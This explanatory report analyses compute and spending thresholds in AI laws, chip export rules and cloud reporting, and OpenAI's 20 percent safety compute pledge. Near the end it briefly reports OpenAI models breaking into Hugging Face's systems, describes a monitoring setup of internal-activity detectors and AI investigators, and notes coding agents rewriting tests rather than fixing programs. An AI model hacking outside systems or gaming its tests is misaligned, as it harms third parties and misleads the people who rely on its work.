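| Model changes owner | No ownership filing | New disclosure statement | New disclosure statement |

A joint venture can be a separate company or just a contract between partners. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers both, because its definition of a person includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". Illinois law uses the same phrase. If companies A and B in the earlier example had coordinated their training runs, either state could add their compute together and treat them as a single frontier developer. That would be much harder if B had only downloaded A's model.

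Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that California has no counterpart to New York's university exemption. That exemption covers accredited institutions in New York State, but only "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. A separate clause exempts Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. A Massachusetts university whose model operates in New York is not exempt, and neither is a company that trains a model with a New York university. Public universities might be outside the New York and Illinois laws anyway, because both laws' definitions of a person end with "any other nongovernmental organization".

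The rules on transferred models have a bigger gap. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a statement of who owns it and renew the statement whenever ownership of the model passes to someone else. But buying a finished model does not make a company a frontier developer, because the company hasn't trained it. In the EU, the buyer would be responsible if it put the model on the market under its own name. In California and New York, the seller remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" the model, even though it no longer controls the model's use. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains", so the seller's status there is less certain.

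New York and Illinois may have tried to close this gap. Both let the regulator fine "any person" $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model" in the state without a current filing. That could include the buyer, but neither text defines a large frontier model, and only large frontier developers have to file. If the buyer acquires the whole lab instead, the lab stays a frontier developer, the buyer becomes its affiliate, and the buyer's revenue counts. A big company that wants the model but not the duties therefore has a reason to buy only the model.

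### Spending in the federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It kept the 10^26 threshold but added a revenue condition to the basic category, so a company was a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers.

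The condition would have exempted a lab with billions from investors but no product for sale. Such a lab could have trained a model of any size and used it internally without taking on any of the draft's duties for frontier developers. It could also have had some control over when those duties began by delaying sales.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, drops that condition. Any entity that trains or begins to train a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The Act has two further categories, each requiring a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Both tests include affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months.

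| Category | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A large developer must publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check each year that it follows the framework. A very large developer must also have a government-licensed organisation assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

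AI spending covers money "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how it appears in the company's accounts or tax returns. If a lab buys chips for $1.2 billion and uses them only for training, its accounts would normally spread the cost over the chips' useful life. Over six years, that is $200 million a year, or $600 million in three years, which is below the $1 billion threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the full $1.2 billion counts as soon as the lab pays or owes it. But the whole sum drops out after 36 months, even if the lab is still training models on the same chips.

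The bill also requires a new count on the first day of every month. Suppose a lab that has already spent $2 billion on AI starts selling a product in January 2027 and earns $60 million a month. It would pass the revenue test on 1 February 2027. In California, it would not count as large until 1 January 2028, based on its 2027 revenue of $720 million.

But because the categories require both revenue and spending, the bill only partly solves the problem of labs without revenue. For example, two developers without affiliates might each have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. One is a lab that has spent $3 billion on AI in three years and has no revenue. The other is a retailer that has revenue of $20 billion a year and has spent $300 million on AI over the same period.

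| Text | Lab without revenue | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Three state laws | Frontier developer | Large |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered | Large |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

The spending test keeps the retailer out of the large category, which addresses the complaint about company size in *The California Report*. But the lab also stays out because it fails the revenue test, although it has spent three times the required amount on AI. If the bill required either $50 million in revenue or $1 billion in AI spending, both the lab and the retailer would count as large. Using only the spending test for large developers would cover the lab but not the retailer.

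The bill's definition of an affiliate could also reduce its reach. Both federal texts count an entity as another's affiliate only if it controls the other, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it "through an intermediary". The state laws also include direct control. Under a literal reading of the federal texts, a parent company that owns a lab directly is not the lab's affiliate, but it becomes one if it puts a holding company in between. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by adding "directly".

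The bill would also let an official in the Department of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. If such improvements made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, lowering the threshold would be sensible but would require a new act of Congress.

The FRONTIER Act, which has not become law, would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models.

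### One lab, one investor and a joint venture

Suppose a lab had $300 million in revenue last year. An investor with $5 billion in revenue owns 40 percent of the lab. The lab and the investor also each own half of a joint venture, a separate company with no revenue, which has trained a model using 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

For the FRONTIER Act, we assume that over the past 36 months the lab had $600 million in revenue and the investor had $14 billion. In that time, the venture spent $700 million on AI, the lab spent $500 million (not counting what it paid into the venture), and the investor spent another $2 billion.

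The venture trained the model, so it is the frontier developer. Who controls the venture determines how much revenue and spending counts toward its total.

| Control | Revenue last year | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner controls the venture | $0 | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Only the lab controls it | $300 million | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large |
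| The investor controls the lab, or both owners jointly control the venture | $5.3 billion | Large | Large | Large |

All three cases are plausible with the same shareholdings. Two owners with half the votes each can block one another, so a lawyer could argue that neither controls the venture. A contract that lets the lab choose the managers would favour the second case. If the investor controls the lab, the investor can direct both halves of the venture, which leads to the third case.

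The FRONTIER Act gives a different result from the state laws in the second case because the lab and the venture together spent $1.2 billion on AI. In the third case the total is $3.2 billion, below the $10 billion threshold for a very large developer. The table assumes that the federal definitions include direct control. On a literal reading, the lab would not be an affiliate in the second case, so the venture would drop to the basic category under the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act draft would not cover it.

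A rule that counted revenue in proportion to ownership, as the EU does for some partly owned firms, would avoid the argument about control. It would count half of the lab's revenue and half of the investor's, a total of $2.65 billion, so the venture would be large in every case. California's original threshold of $100 million would have made the venture large in the second case as well.

The lab might also be a frontier developer in its own right. All the texts include anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model (in Illinois, "initiates"), but they don't specify whether that covers only starting a run on one's own chips or also ordering one from somebody else. If it covers ordering and the lab ordered the run, the duties would apply to the lab too.

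Now suppose the venture is only a contract, and the lab and the investor each do half of the training on their own chips. Each uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. New York and Illinois count the joint venture as a person, so its total is 1.6 × 10^26 and it is a frontier developer. California's definitions don't make clear whether the venture is a person. A court there could treat the whole project as one training run that both partners initiated, but the partners could reply that neither exceeded the threshold.

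Ownership lists would help a regulator check the answer. In New York and Illinois, a privately held developer has to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer's list starts at 50 percent, so it would omit a 40 percent investor. The larger weakness is that only large frontier developers have to file. If the venture decides it has no affiliates, it doesn't count as large and doesn't file a list, and the regulator may never learn about the investor. Requiring every frontier developer to file would fix this with little added burden.

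### Regulating the company instead of the model

All these laws still apply only where there is a model above 10^26 operations. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue for rules triggered by a company's characteristics, which could include its spending on AI research and development.

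Many safety measures apply to a company more than to any one model. Protection against theft, channels for whistleblowers and rules for internal use cover all of a developer's models, including unfinished ones. A company-based rule also doesn't depend on which model passes a threshold. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each. It has used 9 × 10^26 in total, but none of the models is a frontier model, so neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act applies. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, renting the chips alone would cost about $630 million. With salaries, data and failed experiments, the developer could well exceed $1 billion. A rule based only on spending would then cover it, and nobody would have to decide how much of a shared dataset or base model belongs to each of the ten.

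Spending is also easier to check than compute, because companies keep invoices and payroll records that auditors already know how to examine. But it is no better as a measure of risk, because a small company can produce a dangerous model, particularly if it starts from someone else's. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

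A spending rule still has to account for some shared resources. A developer might buy a data centre for $2 billion and use 40 percent of its capacity for training and 60 percent for answering customers' requests. The FRONTIER Act counts spending "attributable to" AI development and training, and doesn't mention serving customers. Counting the full $2 billion would put the developer above the threshold for a large developer, while counting only the training share, $800 million, would leave it below. The bill's definitions don't specify which method to use.

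Computing shared between companies is harder to count. If an investor pays for its stake in a lab with $1 billion in cloud credits, the lab gets computing power without paying cash. The bill doesn't specify whether the lab has "paid or incurred" that amount when it receives the credits, when it uses them, or not at all. If the investor is an affiliate, its own spending to provide the computing might also count, and the same computing could be counted twice. If the investor is not an affiliate and the credits don't count as the lab's spending, $1 billion of training could be missing from the total.

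A company-based rule therefore settles how to count compute shared between models inside one company, but the outcome then depends more on which businesses count as part of that company. That is probably a good trade-off, because nobody knows how to measure how much a shared dataset contributes to a particular model, while lawyers and accountants have long experience in deciding which companies belong together. Legislators would have to draw on that experience, though, and none of the five texts defines control. They could presume that anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a developer controls it unless the developer proves otherwise, and count every partner in a joint venture as an affiliate of the venture. The investor in the example would then have to show that its 40 percent stake gives it no control over the lab, and even if it did, its revenue would still count toward the venture's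 total.

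## Chip thresholds: shared data centres, owners and cloud accounts

The EU and US rules in the last two sections start from a model or the company that trains it. A government can also count the chips, which somebody has to buy, install and power before anyone can train a model on them. But companies often share data centres and use more than one, so a rule about chips has to settle which machines to count together and who is responsible for them.

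### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. Until the secretary wrote a definition, the one in the order applied, which appears in the Federal Register (2023). A cluster had to meet three conditions:

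- The machines stand in a single data centre.
- A network faster than 100 gigabits per second connects them "transitively", which means that a chain of fast links between two machines is enough.
- Their theoretical maximum capacity is 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The network condition excludes few AI clusters. Speeds of at least 400 gigabits per second are standard in modern data centres, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

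The capacity condition uses the chips' peak speed, so a chip counts in full even if it is idle or busy answering customers' requests. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. The threshold therefore works out at

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips.

Other chips count in proportion to their speed. The A100 from the first section performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 0.3 H100-equivalents, so a cluster would need about 320,000 A100s to reach the threshold.

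At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the order also required developers to report a model. A cluster half that size would need 58 days, which is still practical for a training run. The cluster test therefore did not guarantee that the government would know about every cluster able to train such a model.

Now imagine 120,000 H100s, which have a combined capacity of 1.2 × 10^20, divided equally between two tenants or two buildings.

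| Arrangement | Capacity per cluster | Over 10^20? |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre and one network; a landlord owns all the chips | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes |
| One data centre and one network; each tenant owns half | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes, but unclear who reports |
| One data centre; each half has its own network | 0.6 × 10^20 | No |
| Two buildings on one site with a fast link | 1.2 or 0.6 × 10^20 | Unclear |
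| Two cities | 0.6 × 10^20 | No |

If a landlord owns the chips and rents them out, the landlord possesses the whole cluster and has to report it. The number of tenants doesn't matter, because the test applies to the machines, not their users. If two tenants each bring their own chips, the cluster is just as large, but neither tenant possesses all of it. The order's reporting provisions don't specify whether each tenant must then report the full cluster or neither has to report anything.

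Tenants often want separate networks for security, which could put each half below the threshold. But a single fast link between the networks would join all 120,000 chips into one cluster, because indirect (transitive) connections count. Whether the two buildings count as one "datacenter" is unclear because the reporting provisions don't define the term, so an operator could describe them as one campus or as two data centres.

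The order also didn't specify the format of the arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for training, as in 16-bit. At that speed, about 50,000 chips are enough to reach the threshold, and each half of the example reaches 1.2 × 10^20 by itself. All the arrangements in the table would then be over the threshold.

The order did not add up an owner's chips across data centres, so a company with 90,000 H100s in each of ten data centres, or 900,000 in all, would have had no cluster to report. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a later order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one.

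### Countries, buyers and parents in the AI Diffusion Rule

Just before the revocation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls US exports, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule counted chips by owner and by country, regardless of where in the country they were. The bureau wanted to keep the largest groups of advanced chips in countries where it saw little risk of theft or resale to China.

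Its unit was total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the speed doubles but the number of bits halves, so the TPP stays the same. This avoids the dispute over number formats that the executive order left open.

The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if the buyer certified how it would use them. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, remained under existing strict controls. Buyers everywhere else faced limits on the quantity they could buy.

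| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved national company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The country cap covered licensed purchases by companies that had no special approval. A government that gave security assurances could get the cap raised from about 50,000 H100-equivalents to up to about 100,000. Chips that broke, left the country or changed hands no longer counted. The rule's preamble is unclear about the counting period. In one passage, the cap is a cumulative total up to the end of 2027. In another, the bureau adds up the chips it has licensed "in a given calendar year". If the total restarted every January, a country could receive 150,000 H100-equivalents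 over the three years instead of 50,000.

Small orders needed no licence. The exemption's limit applied to each "ultimate consignee", the company that owned the chips after delivery, and covered its purchases from all exporters. The company had to certify its total before each purchase, and it couldn't use the exemption for chips from a distributor. The Census Bureau's notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, describes the limit as "per end user", but the owner and the user differ when a company buys chips to rent out.

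Separate buyers under one owner appear to have received separate allowances. If a Brazilian parent company buys 4,800 H100s, the order comes to about 76 million TPP, which needs a licence and uses almost a tenth of Brazil's cap. If three of its subsidiaries buy 1,600 each instead, each order is about 25 million TPP and fits the exemption. The preamble addresses whether a small buyer has a parent in China or another embargoed country, but it doesn't require sister companies to add up their orders. Exempt orders also seem not to use up the country cap, because the bureau planned to count licensed chips. On that reading, thirty buyers using their full allowance could together import more in one year than the country's cap allows for three years.

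The bureau would have had some of the information needed to notice this, because exporters had to send it each buyer's certificate and notify it of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Elsewhere the rule did count company groups as a unit. For example, an exemption for chip manufacturing defined a firm to include its parents, its subsidiaries and "other subsidiaries of the same parent".

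Large companies from the United States and its 18 listed partners could apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. Such a company could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside these 19 countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside them. A company with headquarters in the United States also had to keep at least half there. Here too, the total included chips owned by the company's parents and subsidiaries.

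For a US group with one million H100-equivalents, these percentages allow 250,000 outside the listed countries, 70,000 in any one unlisted country and 500,000 outside the United States. Two subsidiaries with 40,000 each in Brazil would together exceed the 7 percent limit, though either alone would be under it. Counting the whole group can also help a small subsidiary. One that owns 100,000 chips could place only 7,000 in Brazil if it were counted on its own, whereas its group may place 70,000 there. The definition of the total, unlike the one for manufacturers, doesn't name sister companies, so a lawyer might argue that their chips don't count toward it.

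Companies from most other countries could apply for approval one country at a time. Each approved company had its own allowance, which didn't count toward the country cap and rose every quarter until 2027. The bureau kept these amounts roughly a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Two approved companies in the same country could have had 640,000 H100-equivalents between them by 2027. A company could have doubled its allowance by splitting in two, although both halves would have had to pass a government review.

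The limits that applied to a buyer depended on where it or its ultimate parent was headquartered. A German subsidiary could use the licence exemption for partner countries if its parent was German, but not if its parent was Brazilian. If its parent was Chinese, its licence application would normally have been refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this scrutiny by citing reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries.

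The preamble contradicts itself on the Brazilian-owned subsidiary in Germany. It states that buyers located in a partner country are likely to be approved, yet it applies country caps to buyers whose ultimate parent is elsewhere, although Germany has no cap. Joint ventures would also have raised the previous section's question of control, since a venture owned equally by a German and a Chinese company may have two parents or none.

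Chips in a shared data centre counted toward their owner's total, and the owner had to apply for approval. If another company operated the chips, that company needed approval too. Renting chips didn't use up a tenant's allowance, but buyers under the partner-country exemption had to certify that they wouldn't let customers from other countries rent enough computing power to train a closed model using more than 10^26 operations.

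These caps did not come into force as planned. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The bureau set no new caps at the time but indicated that a replacement rule would follow.

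### Registering clusters above 16 chips

A much lower limit appears in an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Rahman describes it, countries would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The executive order's threshold was more than 6,000 times higher. The agreement would also limit training itself:

| Activity | Training compute | Treatment |
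|---|---|---|
| Model training | 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed but monitored |
| Pre-training | Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Fine-tuning | Above 10^23 | Banned |

At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second and would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, by which time the model would probably be out of date. A developer with a single unregistered cluster is therefore unlikely to train a banned model. But the same chips reach 10^22 operations in 18 days, so the register alone wouldn't reveal all the training that the agreement is meant to monitor.

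Such a low limit covers many machines that nobody would use to train an advanced model. H100s are often sold in servers of eight, and three of those exceed it. If five university laboratories each buy one server and connect them, they must register the resulting cluster of 40 H100-equivalents, even though each laboratory uses only eight on average. If they kept the servers apart, none would have to register, but a laboratory with a deadline couldn't borrow its neighbours' idle chips. The rule would give them a reason not to share. Companies face the same problem when, for instance, a bank's fraud and marketing departments pool their machines.

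Sharing also makes the training limits harder to apply. A university cluster of 400 H100s, running all year at 40 percent of peak, performs about 5 × 10^24 operations, which is five times the pre-training limit. If 200 projects share it equally and each trains one model, each model uses about 2.5 × 10^22 operations. The university hasn't broken the ban, but each model is in the range that requires monitoring. A regulator can't tell this from the cluster's size and total use, so it needs figures for each model.

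Supporters of a low limit can reply that registration isn't a ban and that the university may continue its research. That is fair if registering means filling in a form once a year, but monitoring 200 projects would cost much more and could expose confidential research. Whoever drafts an agreement to stop large training runs will presumably accept many harmless entries in the register to avoid missing one dangerous cluster. A country that only wants to know where its largest machines are would do better with a higher threshold.

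### Who adds up one customer's cloud use?

A developer that owns no chips can rent them from several cloud companies at once, and each company knows only about its own part. If a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations at each of two providers and 3 × 10^25 at a third, it has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, but no provider has a record of more than 10^26 operations.

Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this problem by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Providers would also have had to pass on reports from their foreign resellers, which would have had to verify their customers' identities. Until the department chose other criteria, a training run counted if it required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the 10^20 test.

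The wording attributed the whole cluster to a tenant, even one that rented only part of it. A foreign customer that rented 60,000 H100s to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have been covered if the chips were half of a 120,000-chip cluster, but not if they were all of a 60,000-chip cluster. The order also had each provider report its own customers but didn't direct anyone to combine the reports.

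Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a system that would combine them. They borrow the word "structuring" from finance, where it means breaking a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. A developer could similarly divide a large computing job between periods, accounts or providers, or make it look like another kind of work. Their system, which builds on an earlier proposal by Heim and colleagues, rests on five assumptions:

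- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the largest training jobs.
- Providers can measure each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They can verify who their customers are, much as banks do.
- They can share information about large jobs with each other or with a central regulator.
- Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months, because a later one would be outdated.

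Providers would first sort jobs into training, possible training and other work, based on what the customer declares and on measurements such as the number of operations. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest checking totals of 10^24 or more, since several smaller jobs may belong together. All the jobs in the example with three providers would therefore be counted. The system would add up each customer's possible training jobs over time, along with jobs that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. A customer whose total exceeded the threshold would be inspected rather than automatically penalised.

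It would also flag customers by the computing speed they rent. Seferis and Fist want to make a hidden project take at least three years, by which time other developers will have moved ahead. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes an average of about 10^18 per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. A customer that rents more than this for what may be training might be questioned, even though this speed is a hundredth of the executive order's cluster threshold.

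Many of these customers would be harmless. A company with 30 research teams, each training a separate model with 4 × 10^24 operations, has a total of 1.2 × 10^26 but no model near 10^26. A reseller could look like one very large customer. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they consider a missed training run worse and expect that few companies can afford training at this scale. After an alarm, an inspector would have to find out which jobs belong to the same model, as with the university cluster.

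The system could also make the opposite error, because it starts from a customer's identity. A lab and its subsidiary could each use 6 × 10^25 operations under their own names, and checking their names and payment details doesn't necessarily show that they are connected. The register would therefore also need information about owners and some test of control like the ones in the previous section.

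Measuring jobs is probably easier than sharing the data, since providers already collect much of it for billing and maintenance. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that sharing is only partly in place. Providers could replace names with customer codes to protect privacy, but the codes would have to match across companies for anyone to add up the entries. The United States, the EU and China would also have to cooperate, because otherwise a customer could run part of a job with a provider whose government doesn't take part. Some developers own their data centres, so they would be reporting their own jobs.

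Seferis and Fist acknowledge several technical weaknesses. The public data on cloud jobs doesn't represent the largest training runs, so sorting jobs needs more research. The thresholds would also have to fall as algorithms improve, by about two thirds a year on the estimate they use. Removing the safeguards from a published model can take little computing power, so a search for large jobs wouldn't find it. Detection could also fail if separate groups of chips could train parts of one model with almost no communication. When Seferis and Fist wrote, such methods had been tested mainly on much smaller models, and the two doubted that they would work at the largest scale.

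Rahman's simulation, which extrapolates from published experiments, indicates that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds using only clusters below the 16-chip limit.

He proposes to keep the limit on computing power and add a limit on the AI chips' memory. H100-equivalents measure only speed, and two clusters of equal speed can have very different amounts of memory. Memory limits the size of the model a cluster can train, because the model's parameters and intermediate results have to fit in it. A cluster would have to register if it exceeded either limit, which would make large-scale training on unregistered machines harder.

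The first limit already covers some shared university and company machines, and the second would add more. The second limit would still apply to each cluster separately, so an owner with many clusters, each below both limits, would have nothing to register. Rahman also recommends tracking chips and examining companies' accounts, which could fill that gap because an owner's purchases can be added up wherever the chips are.

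## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge: what counts as safety compute

Under the rules in the last three sections, a company usually gains by reporting less compute. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because this pledge sets a minimum, OpenAI instead gains by classing as much work as possible as safety work.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words the pledge in two ways. In the first paragraph, OpenAI announced a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). It said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The first version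 gives no time period, and a reader could easily take "this effort" to mean the new team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which leaves out "secured to date".

### Eight hundred units or twenty

Neither version explains how to calculate the 20 percent. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2024), cites a source who said the team never found out. Over four years, the promise could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

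Suppose a company has 100 units of chips in the first year and triples its fleet every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700. Over four years, that adds up to 4,000 unit-years (one unit-year is one unit running for one year).

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the whole fleet | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
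| 20% of the first year's fleet, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| The same 20%, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same 20%, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

Under the first reading, safety researchers get 40 times as much compute as under the last two. That reading fits Leike's tweet, but it fits the announcement only if OpenAI had already secured all the chips it would use until 2027. "Secured" is also unclear, because it could include chips that a company has ordered but not yet received. If the company in the example had already ordered the 200 units it adds in the second year, it would have secured 300. A fifth of that is 60 units a year from the second year on, for a total of 200 unit-years, or 5 percent of all compute.

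Growth also makes it easier to wait, because seventeen units are 17 percent of the fleet in the first year but only 0.6 percent in the fourth. A company that postpones most of its contribution can therefore technically keep its promise with a small share of its later fleet, while its safety researchers go without most of the promised compute for three years.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was far below that share. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team down. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did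 not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

The age of the hardware matters because a team's share of the chips can differ from its share of the computing power. If a company has 500 H100s and 500 older A100s, a team that gets 20 A100s has 2 percent of the chips but slightly less than 1 percent of the computing power, because each A100 is worth about 0.3 H100-equivalents.

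Leike publicly made the same complaint as Kahn's anonymous sources. Few researchers ever think they have enough compute, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a figure that would refute the complaint. If the New Yorker's number is right, the team's first year fits the pledge only if most of the compute was to come at the end. OpenAI would then have until July 2027 to provide the rest, though it would have to go to other teams.

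### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other US senators (2024) asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. They, too, left out "secured to date". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured, over several years, and had always meant it for safety work across the company. He didn't give a current percentage. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

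OpenAI is right that the announcement mentioned contributions from many teams, so compute used outside the new team could count. But the pledged compute was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse, bias and other problems. Under Altman's wording, that existing work could count too. If it already used 15 of the 100 units in the example, a pledge of 20 additional units would bring the total to 35, while Altman's version would require only five more units.

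### The other 20 percent

A second figure of 20 percent appeared in August 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also suspected that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an expanded monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger AI investigators, which can alert staff. The system covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers all use with tools.

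OpenAI estimated the cost at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though it varies a lot between tasks. Inference means running a model to get output from it. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured, whereas this is a surcharge on one kind of use. To turn it into a share of all compute, let x be the monitored inference as a fraction of the company's compute before monitoring. Monitoring adds 0.2x, so its share of the new total is

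0.2x ÷ (1 + 0.2x).

If 30 percent of the compute is monitored inference, monitoring makes up 5.7 percent of the total. Even if the company ran only monitored inference, the share would be only 16.7 percent. Outsiders can't calculate the real figure because OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out.

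Some press coverage confused the two quantities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", which is too high for any cluster at that rate. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* correctly says that OpenAI is not devoting 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, but its headline suggests that AI companies devote 20 percent of their resources to it.

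If monitoring counts toward a safety minimum, a company could get closer to a 20 percent quota just by selling more. OpenAI's new monitoring system watches internal work, and a spokesperson said that customers wouldn't pay for it, but a company could monitor its products in the same way. Suppose a company uses 600 units of compute to serve customers and 280 for research, including 20 for safety research. If monitoring all customer use takes 20 percent as much compute as serving customers, it adds 120 units, for a total of 1,000. Safety research is then 2 percent of all compute, or 14 percent with monitoring included. If sales double and research compute stays the same, safety research falls to 1.2 percent, but the combined share rises to 15 percent.

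A more efficient detector would have the opposite effect. If it did the same job with 5 percent instead of 20, the original safety share would drop from 14 to 5.5 percent, although customers would be just as safe.

The argument for counting monitoring is that it can stop an attack today, while research may not help for years, and a company that gets no credit for monitoring may cut it. That's a good reason to require monitoring, but a compute quota is a poor way to do so. A rule could instead set targets for how much risky use a company monitors and how fast its staff react. OpenAI already aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and its staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. Product monitoring shouldn't count toward a promise about research, like the one OpenAI made in 2023.

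### Work with two purposes

Research is also hard to classify, because much of it makes models both safer and more useful. In preference training, for example, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. OpenAI has long treated this as alignment research, but it also makes for a better product. Preference training raised the average test score of one model, Tülu 405B, by three points.

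OpenAI's alignment work in 2026 has the same double effect. It includes training models to be honest about their actions and to stop exploiting flaws in how they are graded. A coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Training the agent not to do this makes it less deceptive and also gives the customer a program that works.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and it doesn't change the model by itself. OpenAI's monitoring uses detectors that read a model's internal activity, which is clearly a safety application. But a researcher who learns why a model does badly at a task may also have learned how to improve it.

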